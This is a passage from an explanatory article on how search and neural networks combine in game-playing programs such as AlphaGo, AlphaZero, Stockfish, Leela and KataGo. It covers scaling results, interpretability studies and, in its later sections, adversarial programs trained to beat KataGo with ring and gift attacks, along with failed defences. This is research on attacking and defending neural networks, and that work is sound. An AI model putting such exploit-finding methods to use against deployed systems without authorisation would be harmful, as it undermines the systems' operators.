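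Threads also need GPUs to evaluate their positions. AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,181 with 40 threads but only one GPU, and that version lost 62% of its games against the version with one thread and eight GPUs. A second GPU raised the rating to 2,738, but going from four to eight added only 40 points.

The full single-machine program is rated 2,890 in both this tournament and the removal experiment, even though it had 2 seconds per move here and 5 in the removal experiment. DeepMind presumably fixed its rating at that value to set both scales. The ratings for different thread counts in this table therefore cannot be compared directly with the ratings for missing parts in the earlier one.

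### Exchanging search for training

More training can also make a program stronger. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search the extra training can replace in Hex, the connection game used in the Expert Iteration experiments. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, saved 2,800 versions and had them play each other. The best versions matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

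Between random and perfect play, the rating of the best available network rose steadily with the computation $C$ used to train it:

$$\text{Elo} \approx 500 \log_{10} C + \text{constant}$$

Ten times the training computation adds 500 points. Doubling it adds about 150, enough to win roughly two thirds of games against the weaker version. These gains were the same for every board size, but each additional row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven.

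Jones then varied how much networks trained for the 9-by-9 board searched during play, from one position to 512. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times the computation during play. For example, a program that uses 225 units of computation per move could reach the same strength with 15 units after ten times as much training, and with 1 unit after a hundred times as much. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position.

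Jones was surprised that training could so easily replace search, because search had seemed to need much less computation. Jones's explanation for the difference is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that may occur.

Training happens once, however, and the program has to search on every move. If training costs $T$ and all the searches the program will ever run cost $S$, ten times more training is worthwhile when

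$$10T + \frac{S}{15} < T + S$$

which means that $S$ must be more than about 9.6 times $T$. A program that plays only a few matches should therefore rely more on search, and one that plays millions of games should rely more on training.

At the speed of its training games, AlphaGo Zero could run about 20,000 simulations in 5 seconds. If Jones's rate held for Go, replacing those simulations would take about 4,500 times as much training. Nobody has shown that it does, and the network would also have to be large enough to store what it learned.

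Some of the pattern appears in other games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar growth in playing strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players place marbles and rotate parts of the board. They also found that strength grows predictably with network size. These games are much smaller than Go.

### Search in training compared with search in play

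In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured separately what search adds in training and in play. They tested MuZero, which has to learn the effects of its moves, on eight tasks: three video games, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9-by-9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

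| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; training targets looked one step ahead | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes during training, and in play | 100% |

Search during training added about 44 percentage points, compared with about 10 for search in play. It gave the program better training targets and led it into situations that were more useful to learn from. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

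But the median hides large differences between tasks. Searching during play made little difference in most tasks, but it was crucial in 9-by-9 Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. The Go result fits AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points. The overall finding that search matters mainly in training therefore should not be applied to Go, where search matters a great deal in both training and play.

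Hamrick and colleagues also found a second reason why search needs a policy network. When they replaced the tree search with a search that tried every move and relied only on value estimates, scores collapsed, even when the program could simulate the task exactly. The value estimates were apparently worst for moves the policy would rarely choose, because those moves seldom lead to positions seen in training. A policy network therefore saves time and keeps the search among positions that the value network can evaluate reliably.

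More search sometimes reduced MuZero's score. With 625 simulations, its median was 4.7 percentage points below the standard program's, possibly because errors in the predicted consequences accumulate. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it works out each new position from the exact rules.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, according to DeepMind (2018). In the earlier 100-game match, played at one minute per move, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero examined 40,000 per second and Elmo 35 million.

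These figures show how selective AlphaZero's search is, but not that it used less computation. AlphaZero runs a large neural network for every new position, while the Stockfish of that time scored positions by adding up handcrafted features. The programs also ran on different kinds of chips, so no simple count gives a fair comparison of their computation.

The 2018 matches tested how much the result depended on the conditions. According to chess24, AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions, but lost with a thirtieth of the time.

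AlphaZero also gained more from additional thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess and shogi.

The victory was clear but modest in Elo terms. AlphaZero scored 57.5% in the 1,000-game match, counting draws as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. Its 28 wins and 72 draws in the 2017 match correspond to a lead of about 100 points. Because so many games were drawn, these leads are not comparable to the gaps of several hundred points in Go.

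### Chess programs in 2026

Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, has since overtaken the AlphaZero design by adding a neural network small enough to run on ordinary processors. The project removed the last of its handmade evaluation in version 16.1. According to the version 18 announcement, Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware.

The April 2026 ratings quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* put Stockfish 208 points ahead of Leela, which implies that Stockfish would score about 77% against it. Other evidence points to a smaller lead, including a rating list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 and Leela at 4,080, with a margin of error of 21 points for Leela. A third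 program, Reckless, leads that list with 4,101. Leela's strength depends heavily on its graphics card, so hardware may explain part of the difference between lists.

Stockfish has also beaten Leela in direct matches. In the September 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, it won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Its score of 57.5% equals AlphaZero's against Stockfish in 2018. Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each of six consecutive finals against Stockfish, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

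Leela did not reach the next final, in April 2026, where Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the preceding division, but over only a few games. Stockfish 19 has since been released, and it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in the project's own tests. Independent testers were just starting to rate it in early September.

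Stockfish's lead shows that a very fast search with a small network can beat a slower search with a large one. But Stockfish also relies on learning, and its development drew indirectly on AlphaZero's method. When the Stockfish project announced version 16, it credited part of its progress to the continuing use of data from Leela, which learned chess through AlphaZero-style self-play.

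## How far a network gets without search

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network, but that figure comes from a single Go network that DeepMind trained in 2017. Later networks play chess very well without search. Researchers have also found some look-ahead in what such networks compute during a forward pass.

### Why one forward pass should fall short

AlphaGo Zero's network does the same amount of computation in each forward pass, whether the position has one obvious move or can be won only by a long, exact sequence. A search can follow that sequence move by move, and the program can search longer when the position is hard.

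A network without search also doesn't check its move against the opponent's replies. If it gives the highest probability to a capture that loses the queen, the program plays the capture, whereas a search would probably find the refutation within a few simulations.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The network learns to predict the share of search visits each move receives, which is only a rough guide to the move that gives it the best chance of winning without search. For example, a sacrifice that is best for a player that can calculate the follow-up may be bad for one that can't. In addition, the training positions come from games between players that search. A network alone makes mistakes that those players avoid, so it reaches positions that seldom occur in its training games and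 is likely to make more mistakes there.

### Ladders

Ladders, the zigzag captures in Go described earlier, show why these limits matter. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone that gives it two, and the attacker fills one of them. Every two defender stones move the front of the group one point diagonally, so a ladder from one corner area to the opposite one lasts about 50 moves, counting both players. The attacker captures the whole group if it reaches the edge of the board, but is left with a trail of weak stones if the group escapes.

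A ladder is long but narrow to search, since each player has only one sensible move at each turn. Following a 50-move ladder to its end takes at least 50 simulations. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in its training games, which is enough if the priors keep directing the search down the same line.

A network without search has to predict the outcome of a ladder in one forward pass. It can learn a shortcut, such as checking whether the defender has a stone on the diagonal ahead. But a stone beside the path may or may not help the defender, and a threat along the way can change the outcome. A network could also trace the ladder one line per layer, but a ladder that crosses 13 lines would then use at least a third of the 39 layers in AlphaGo Zero's smaller network.

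AlphaGo Zero may have learned ladders so late partly because of how it collected data. A player whose search shows that a ladder fails does not start it, so the training games would contain few failed ladders played out on the board. Late learning means that ladders were hard to learn from self-play, not that the finished network misjudged them.

### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

The best-known evidence that a network can play well without search comes from chess. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. For each move, the network divides the chance of winning into 128 equal ranges between 0% and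 100% and assigns a probability to each range. The program plays the move with the highest average chance of winning.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles. Only 1.3% of those puzzles started from a position in its training data, so it did not simply memorise the answers.

In a tournament, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move had a rating of 2,711, compared with 2,299 for the network. The network is therefore a fast but imperfect copy of a searching program. Ratings rose with network size, from 2,025 for a network with 9 million weights to 2,259 for one with 136 million. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether still larger networks would close the gap with Stockfish.

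### Why the network does better against people

The network has a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, 596 points above its rating against other programs. Besides resignations and the separate rating pools, its style of play probably contributes to this gap.

Ruoss and colleagues recruited strong chess players to study the network's games. They found that it attacks aggressively and often sacrifices pieces, sometimes unsoundly. This works well against people, who have little time in blitz to find the refutation, but other programs do find it. In most of the network's losses to those programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn on h3, and White won the bishop by advancing a pawn to g4, a reply that even a very shallow search should have caught.

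The network also had trouble finishing won games. If one move forces checkmate in three moves and another in five, both fall into the highest range, so the network may switch between plans and never complete either. To prevent this, the program played Stockfish's choice among the network's top five moves whenever the network and Stockfish both gave all five a winning chance above 99%. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes some help from search, though only in positions that were already won.

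Ruoss and colleagues call a rating of 2,895 grandmaster level, but it comes from only 174 games. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where each player has hours to think.

### Unfamiliar starting positions

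If a network depends on familiar positions, it should play worse when the pieces start in unusual places. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network in Fischer Random chess, where its rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move, and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Fischer Random, where its rating relative to its opponents' average was about 240 points lower. It still followed the rules almost every time, with 99.4% of its moves in Fischer Random being legal.

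On Lichess, however, the same network had almost equal ratings in the two games, 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled start weakens both sides. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. This network was much weaker than the one that reached 2,895, so the effect may differ in size for stronger networks.

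### Chessformer and BT4

A better network design has since raised the level of play without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately. A mechanism called *attention* controls how much information each square receives from every other square, and Chessformer adjusts these amounts to the position on the board. For example, opposite corners are far apart, but each is relevant to the other if a bishop can move along the diagonal between them.

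The strongest version has 191 million weights and learned from Leela's self-play games, in which the search ran about 600 simulations per move. Like the network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, it therefore learned from a searching program. Monroe and colleagues compared it with earlier networks, fixing the scale by giving the network from Ruoss and colleagues its previous rating of 2,299:

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
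|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Policy output, one forward pass | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer | Value output after every legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million weights | Evaluates every legal move | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Older convolutional Leela network | Policy output, one forward pass | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Older convolutional Leela network | Value output after every legal move | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

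With a single forward pass, Chessformer is rated 75 points above the network trained on Stockfish's evaluations and uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Each rating has a margin of error of almost 40 points, so the difference in strength is less certain than the difference in computation.

The better network also helps when Leela searches, but by less. Chessformer's policy is 278 points stronger than the older network's when neither searches. In the full Leela program, Chessformer added just over 100 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since strong programs draw more often and draws compress rating gaps. But if the search had already been correcting many of the older network's mistakes, a better network should add less.

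The Leela project has released BT4, a network that matches this version of Chessformer in every published dimension and in puzzle accuracy. Miłosz and colleagues therefore treat BT4's rating as 2,374. In August 2026, they described it as the strongest chess network that plays without search.

### What one move of look-ahead adds

Chessformer gains 92 points when it runs its value output on the position after every legal move. To see how this compares with a real search, we can use an earlier tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, which included AlphaZero and an older Leela network in three forms each:

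| Network | Policy alone | One-move look-ahead | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero: Elo rating | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero: puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela: Elo rating | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela: puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Looking one move ahead eliminated nearly two thirds of Leela's puzzle failures but provided only 126 of the 566 Elo points that search added. Each puzzle has one clearly best line, and using the value output to score the position after each move is often enough to find a good move. A whole game also contains many positions where the difference between moves shows only much later.

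In these tests, Leela took about 117 milliseconds per move whether it looked one move ahead or ran a short search, because the one-move program evaluated the legal moves one at a time.

Chessformer with one-move look-ahead, rated 2,466, is about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, rated 2,470. The ratings come from different tournaments, but they are roughly comparable because one network has the same rating, 2,299, in both. However, 400 simulations is a very small search, which AlphaZero would have finished in less than a hundredth of a second at the speed of its 2018 matches.

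### How accuracy falls with depth

BT4 almost always finds an immediate checkmate but often misses longer ones. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on puzzles that force mate in one to five moves. It had to find every move of the solution, with one forward pass for each:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer solutions offer more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If these positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, BT4 finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (its 58.0% success rate on mates in five divided by its 77.2% on mates in four). The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. The first move therefore gets harder to find as the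 mate gets longer, as expected from a fixed amount of computation.

More layers might let a network look further ahead, but they made little difference when Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in small networks while keeping the total number of weights the same. Networks with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, those with 16 solved 81.3%, and those with 32 solved 79.5%. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, so this does not rule out gains from making a network both deeper and larger.

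### Future moves inside the network

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a Leela transformer represents future moves during a forward pass. They chose puzzles that the network solved and that seemed to require looking ahead. They focused on the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they called the first, second and third moves. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek describe and repeat these experiments in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

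In one experiment, researchers changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the correct move no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions, copied its internal numbers for one square from the changed position into the run on the original, and measured how much the probability of the correct first move fell. Copying the numbers for the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect. The network's choice of a first move therefore depended on information about a move two turns later.

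Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the attention mechanism that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. When they cut this connection, the correct first move became much less probable. They trained a small separate model to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this work, their model was right about 90% of the time on solved puzzles.

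A successful prediction shows only that the network contains the information, but the other two experiments show that the network uses it. The evidence mostly concerns a single forcing line in puzzles chosen for that purpose, so it does not show that the network compares many lines or follows them as far as a search can.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how BT4 arrives at the probabilities of individual moves. Lin and colleagues found that BT4 processes candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas Monte Carlo tree search examines one line at a time. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. A search would have found the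 mate as soon as it tried the move, because the rules define the resulting position as a win. BT4 missed only about 12 of the 20,000 mates in one described above.

### Solutions that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the correct move has the highest probability partway through the network but not at the end. They measured the probabilities partway through by skipping the remaining layers and passing the internal numbers straight to the policy output. Doing this after each of the 15 layers gave them one player per layer. The players' tournament ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the whole network.

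In 8,648 collected puzzles, an intermediate layer found the solution but the whole network did not. Of these solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and 76.9% of the correct moves gave check. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

An intermediate layer might have found the right move by luck. To test this, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the dropped puzzles and saw the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move was still present in the network and still influenced the probability of the first. So in many of these puzzles the network had computed at least part of the solution before its last layers favoured another move.

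The last layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this makes the network drop solutions, the researchers changed its internal numbers after the fourteenth layer so that the final policy gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This *steering* recovered 71.7% of the dropped solutions. Changes in random directions had much less effect.

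Steering may do more than restore dropped solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Across the whole set, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe moves causes many failures, but some of the gains may come from a general shift towards attacking moves, which are often correct in puzzles.

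A preference for safety is useful in most positions. The final layer adds about 600 Elo points, so removing it would make the network much weaker. Training on the dropped puzzles would have pushed the network towards the solutions, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on them, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. However, these positions most likely never came up in the training games.

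### What a short search recovers

In 97.0% of the dropped puzzles, the network's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the policy's choice. A one-move look-ahead could recover at most 97.0% of these puzzles, because it would compare all legal moves and another move might have an even higher value.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the Leela program on these puzzles with searches of different lengths. They counted a puzzle as solved if the program played the correct first move. The table also shows a version of Leela that takes its priors from the fourteenth layer instead of the last:

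| Simulations | Dropped puzzles solved, normal priors | Dropped puzzles solved, fourteenth-layer priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead) | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero because the researchers selected puzzles that the policy fails. With eight simulations, the search solves more than half of them. It doesn't solve them all immediately because it depends on the priors as well as the values. The correct move typically has a prior of 16%, so several early simulations may go to other moves. With the fourteenth layer's priors, the correct move typically has a prior of 26%, and the search finds it sooner.

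Without search, the fourteenth layer's priors give the correct move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the whole network solves. With eight simulations, this rises to 98.6%. The final layer is therefore most useful to a program that does not search, because even a short search can make up for most of the difference.

### Training a network to play without search

If imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, it may help to train it on games that it plays without search. Miłosz and colleagues did this with BT4. The network chose each move from one forward pass, and the training program compared its value estimates before and after the move:

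$$A = (1 - v(s')) - v(s)$$

Here $v$ is the expected score of the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and $s'$ is the position after the move. Suppose a player's expected score is 0.60 before a move and the opponent's is 0.30 after it. The player's expected score has then risen to 0.70, so $A$ is 0.10. The move becomes more probable if $A$ is positive, as it is here, and less probable if $A$ is negative. The policy thus learns from the value output's estimate of the position one move later.

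This rule needs a restraint, because a move that drops to zero probability never gets another trial. Without one, BT4 came to play a single opening line 99.9% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original BT4:

$$\beta \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ is the new one and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It has the same form as the penalty in the analysis of visit counts by Grill and colleagues. It grows without limit if the new policy stops considering a move that the original found plausible.

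After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. Playing strength hardly changed. The best of eight versions gained 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. The true gain may be smaller, since the best of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

The training mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the positions where BT4 had chosen wrongly, the correct move was its second choice. The new network corrected about 41% of the errors in which BT4 had given the correct move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 in which it had given less than 5%. A search can try even such moves if it runs long enough.

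Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of BT4 directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any version trained by self-play, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. Against the original, it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. They attribute the loss of strength to training on a fixed set of positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Puzzles always contain a winning move, which most positions in ordinary games lack.

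This result is also a reason for caution about steering, since a network can improve on puzzles without becoming a stronger player. One move of look-ahead during play reduced Chessformer's puzzle failures from 6.5% to 2.8% and added 92 Elo points. Self-play training had a smaller effect on BT4, reducing its failures from 6.1% to 5.1% and adding at most about 17 points.

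## Where search and network fail together

Even a short search corrects most of the tactical mistakes a network makes on its own. But the search gets both its priors and its position values from that network, so it can inherit the network's errors.

As described earlier, a good move with a very low prior can wait hundreds of thousands of simulations for its first visit.

A wrong value can mislead the search even when the search examines the right moves. Suppose a large group is already lost, but the network values every position at +0.98 until the opponent captures it. If 99 simulations stop before the capture and one reaches it and returns −1, the average is +0.96, which still corresponds to a 98% chance of winning.

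Errors in the network's value estimates and move priors tend to occur together. If the network wrongly treats a group as safe, it also gives low priors to the moves that attack it. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so neither is likely to attack the group, and few training games reveal the mistake.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee had lost the first three games against AlphaGo in 2016 when he played move 78 of the fourth. According to Gigaom, the 1-in-10,000 chance mentioned earlier was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play that move.

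AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote during the game that the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo later resigned.

The low probability can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for move 78, but not why it replied badly. Once Lee had played the move, the search started from the new position, so the move's prior no longer mattered. The value network still overestimated AlphaGo's chances for another eight moves. This version also used rollouts, but they evidently did not correct its reply.

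After the game, David Silver said it was difficult to predict where self-play would leave gaps in AlphaGo's knowledge. According to beSUCCESS, he said that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone".

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Six years later, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a systematic way to look for such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they describe training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

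The adversary learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, with three main changes:

- It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and trained only on its own moves.
- Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. This treats KataGo as if it played without search, which is inaccurate but much cheaper than simulating its whole search.
- It started with random weights and played early, weaker versions of KataGo first. As it improved, the researchers introduced later versions and then let KataGo search more.

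The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

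They repeated the training against the protected KataGo, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It used 600 simulations per move and also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move. With ten million, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it still lost most of its games. The last two percentages are imprecise because each comes from only 50 games.

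The adversary's wins depend on a specific flaw in KataGo. It is otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

### The ring of stones

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which the adversary began the encirclement at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to complete it, using stones that had seemed dead.

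For most of such a game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence. Its confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group. A human player would see the danger much earlier.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that Go programs have difficulty judging ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare. The network may have learned a local method for judging a group's safety that works for ordinary groups but not for large rings.

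Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The network's internal numbers were fairly similar for both positions up to layer 25, but a few sets of them differed strongly at layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same sets of numbers. These findings link part of the network to the error but do not explain how the network judges a ring.

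### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on the online server KGS, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open Go program, when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

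The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but Wang points out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human player would rank among the top 250 players. Wang, a weak amateur, can beat the adversary, so ordinary playing strength cannot explain its wins. People have since used the ring attack against both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

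DeepMind's design has similar problems. Timbers and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, trained an opponent against a replica of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

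In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. One ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. FAR.AI, the research institute that led the study, explains in *Beyond the Board* that this might have helped with large rings.

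New or retrained adversaries beat all of the defended programs:

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
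| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating a position forbids that capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

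The transformer result shows that convolutional layers are not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore some kinds of attack. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another network design would solve the problem.

The nine-round defence failed because KataGo learned to resist particular ring attacks rather than ring attacks in general. To a human player, the different rings pose much the same problem and are all easy to handle. KataGo usually beat each adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time, but a small change to the ring could still defeat it. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against them, which limited how many it could learn from.

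### What more search repairs

More search makes KataGo harder to beat and increases the computation needed to train an attack against it. The gift attack works much less well when KataGo searches longer, and the separately trained ring attack's win rate falls from 81% to 4% as KataGo goes from 512 to 4,096 simulations. Training the ring adversary to beat KataGo at 1,024 simulations took slightly more than four times as much computation as training it to beat KataGo at 256, largely because the training games required more computation.

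A search can detect a premature pass relatively easily, because if the opponent also passes, the game ends and the rules determine the result. A ring is harder to detect because the capture may be many moves away and the network misjudges most positions before it. This probably explains why some ring attacks still work against very long searches.

Longer analysis also corrects errors that no adversary has exploited. KataGo's opening books for the 9-by-9 board store the results of very extensive searches. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the latest version is roughly 70% larger, and that most of the main drawn lines kept their evaluations while some other variations changed considerably. So even on a small board, the earlier searches had left some errors, although they were much longer than any search in a normal game.

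### Connect Four and Chomp

Nobody knows perfect play for full-size Go, so researchers can find KataGo's mistakes only when an opponent or a longer search exposes them. In smaller games, a solver can check every move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) did this for Connect Four and Chomp.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with every square below it, to its right, or both. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. The solver gives each position $s$ a *Grundy number*:

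$$g(s) = \mathrm{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is reachable in one move}\}$$

Here, mex means the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not in the set. If $g(s)$ is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, at least one move leads to a position with Grundy number 0, and the player must choose such a move to keep the win.

On square boards, the first player can win by removing everything except the top row and left column, then copying each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, and vice versa. The standard AlphaZero program made every winning move in the sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards. No rule this simple is known for rectangular boards in general, and the program did much worse on those.

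Kong and colleagues also trained a version that learned from the solver's best moves during self-play:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + L_{\text{value}} + \lambda L_{\text{solver}}$$

The first two terms are the usual AlphaZero losses. The third rewards the policy network for giving high probability to the solver's best moves, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search itself stayed the same. For each version, the researchers checked 60 complete games from the normal starting position and a smaller set of positions reached by random moves:

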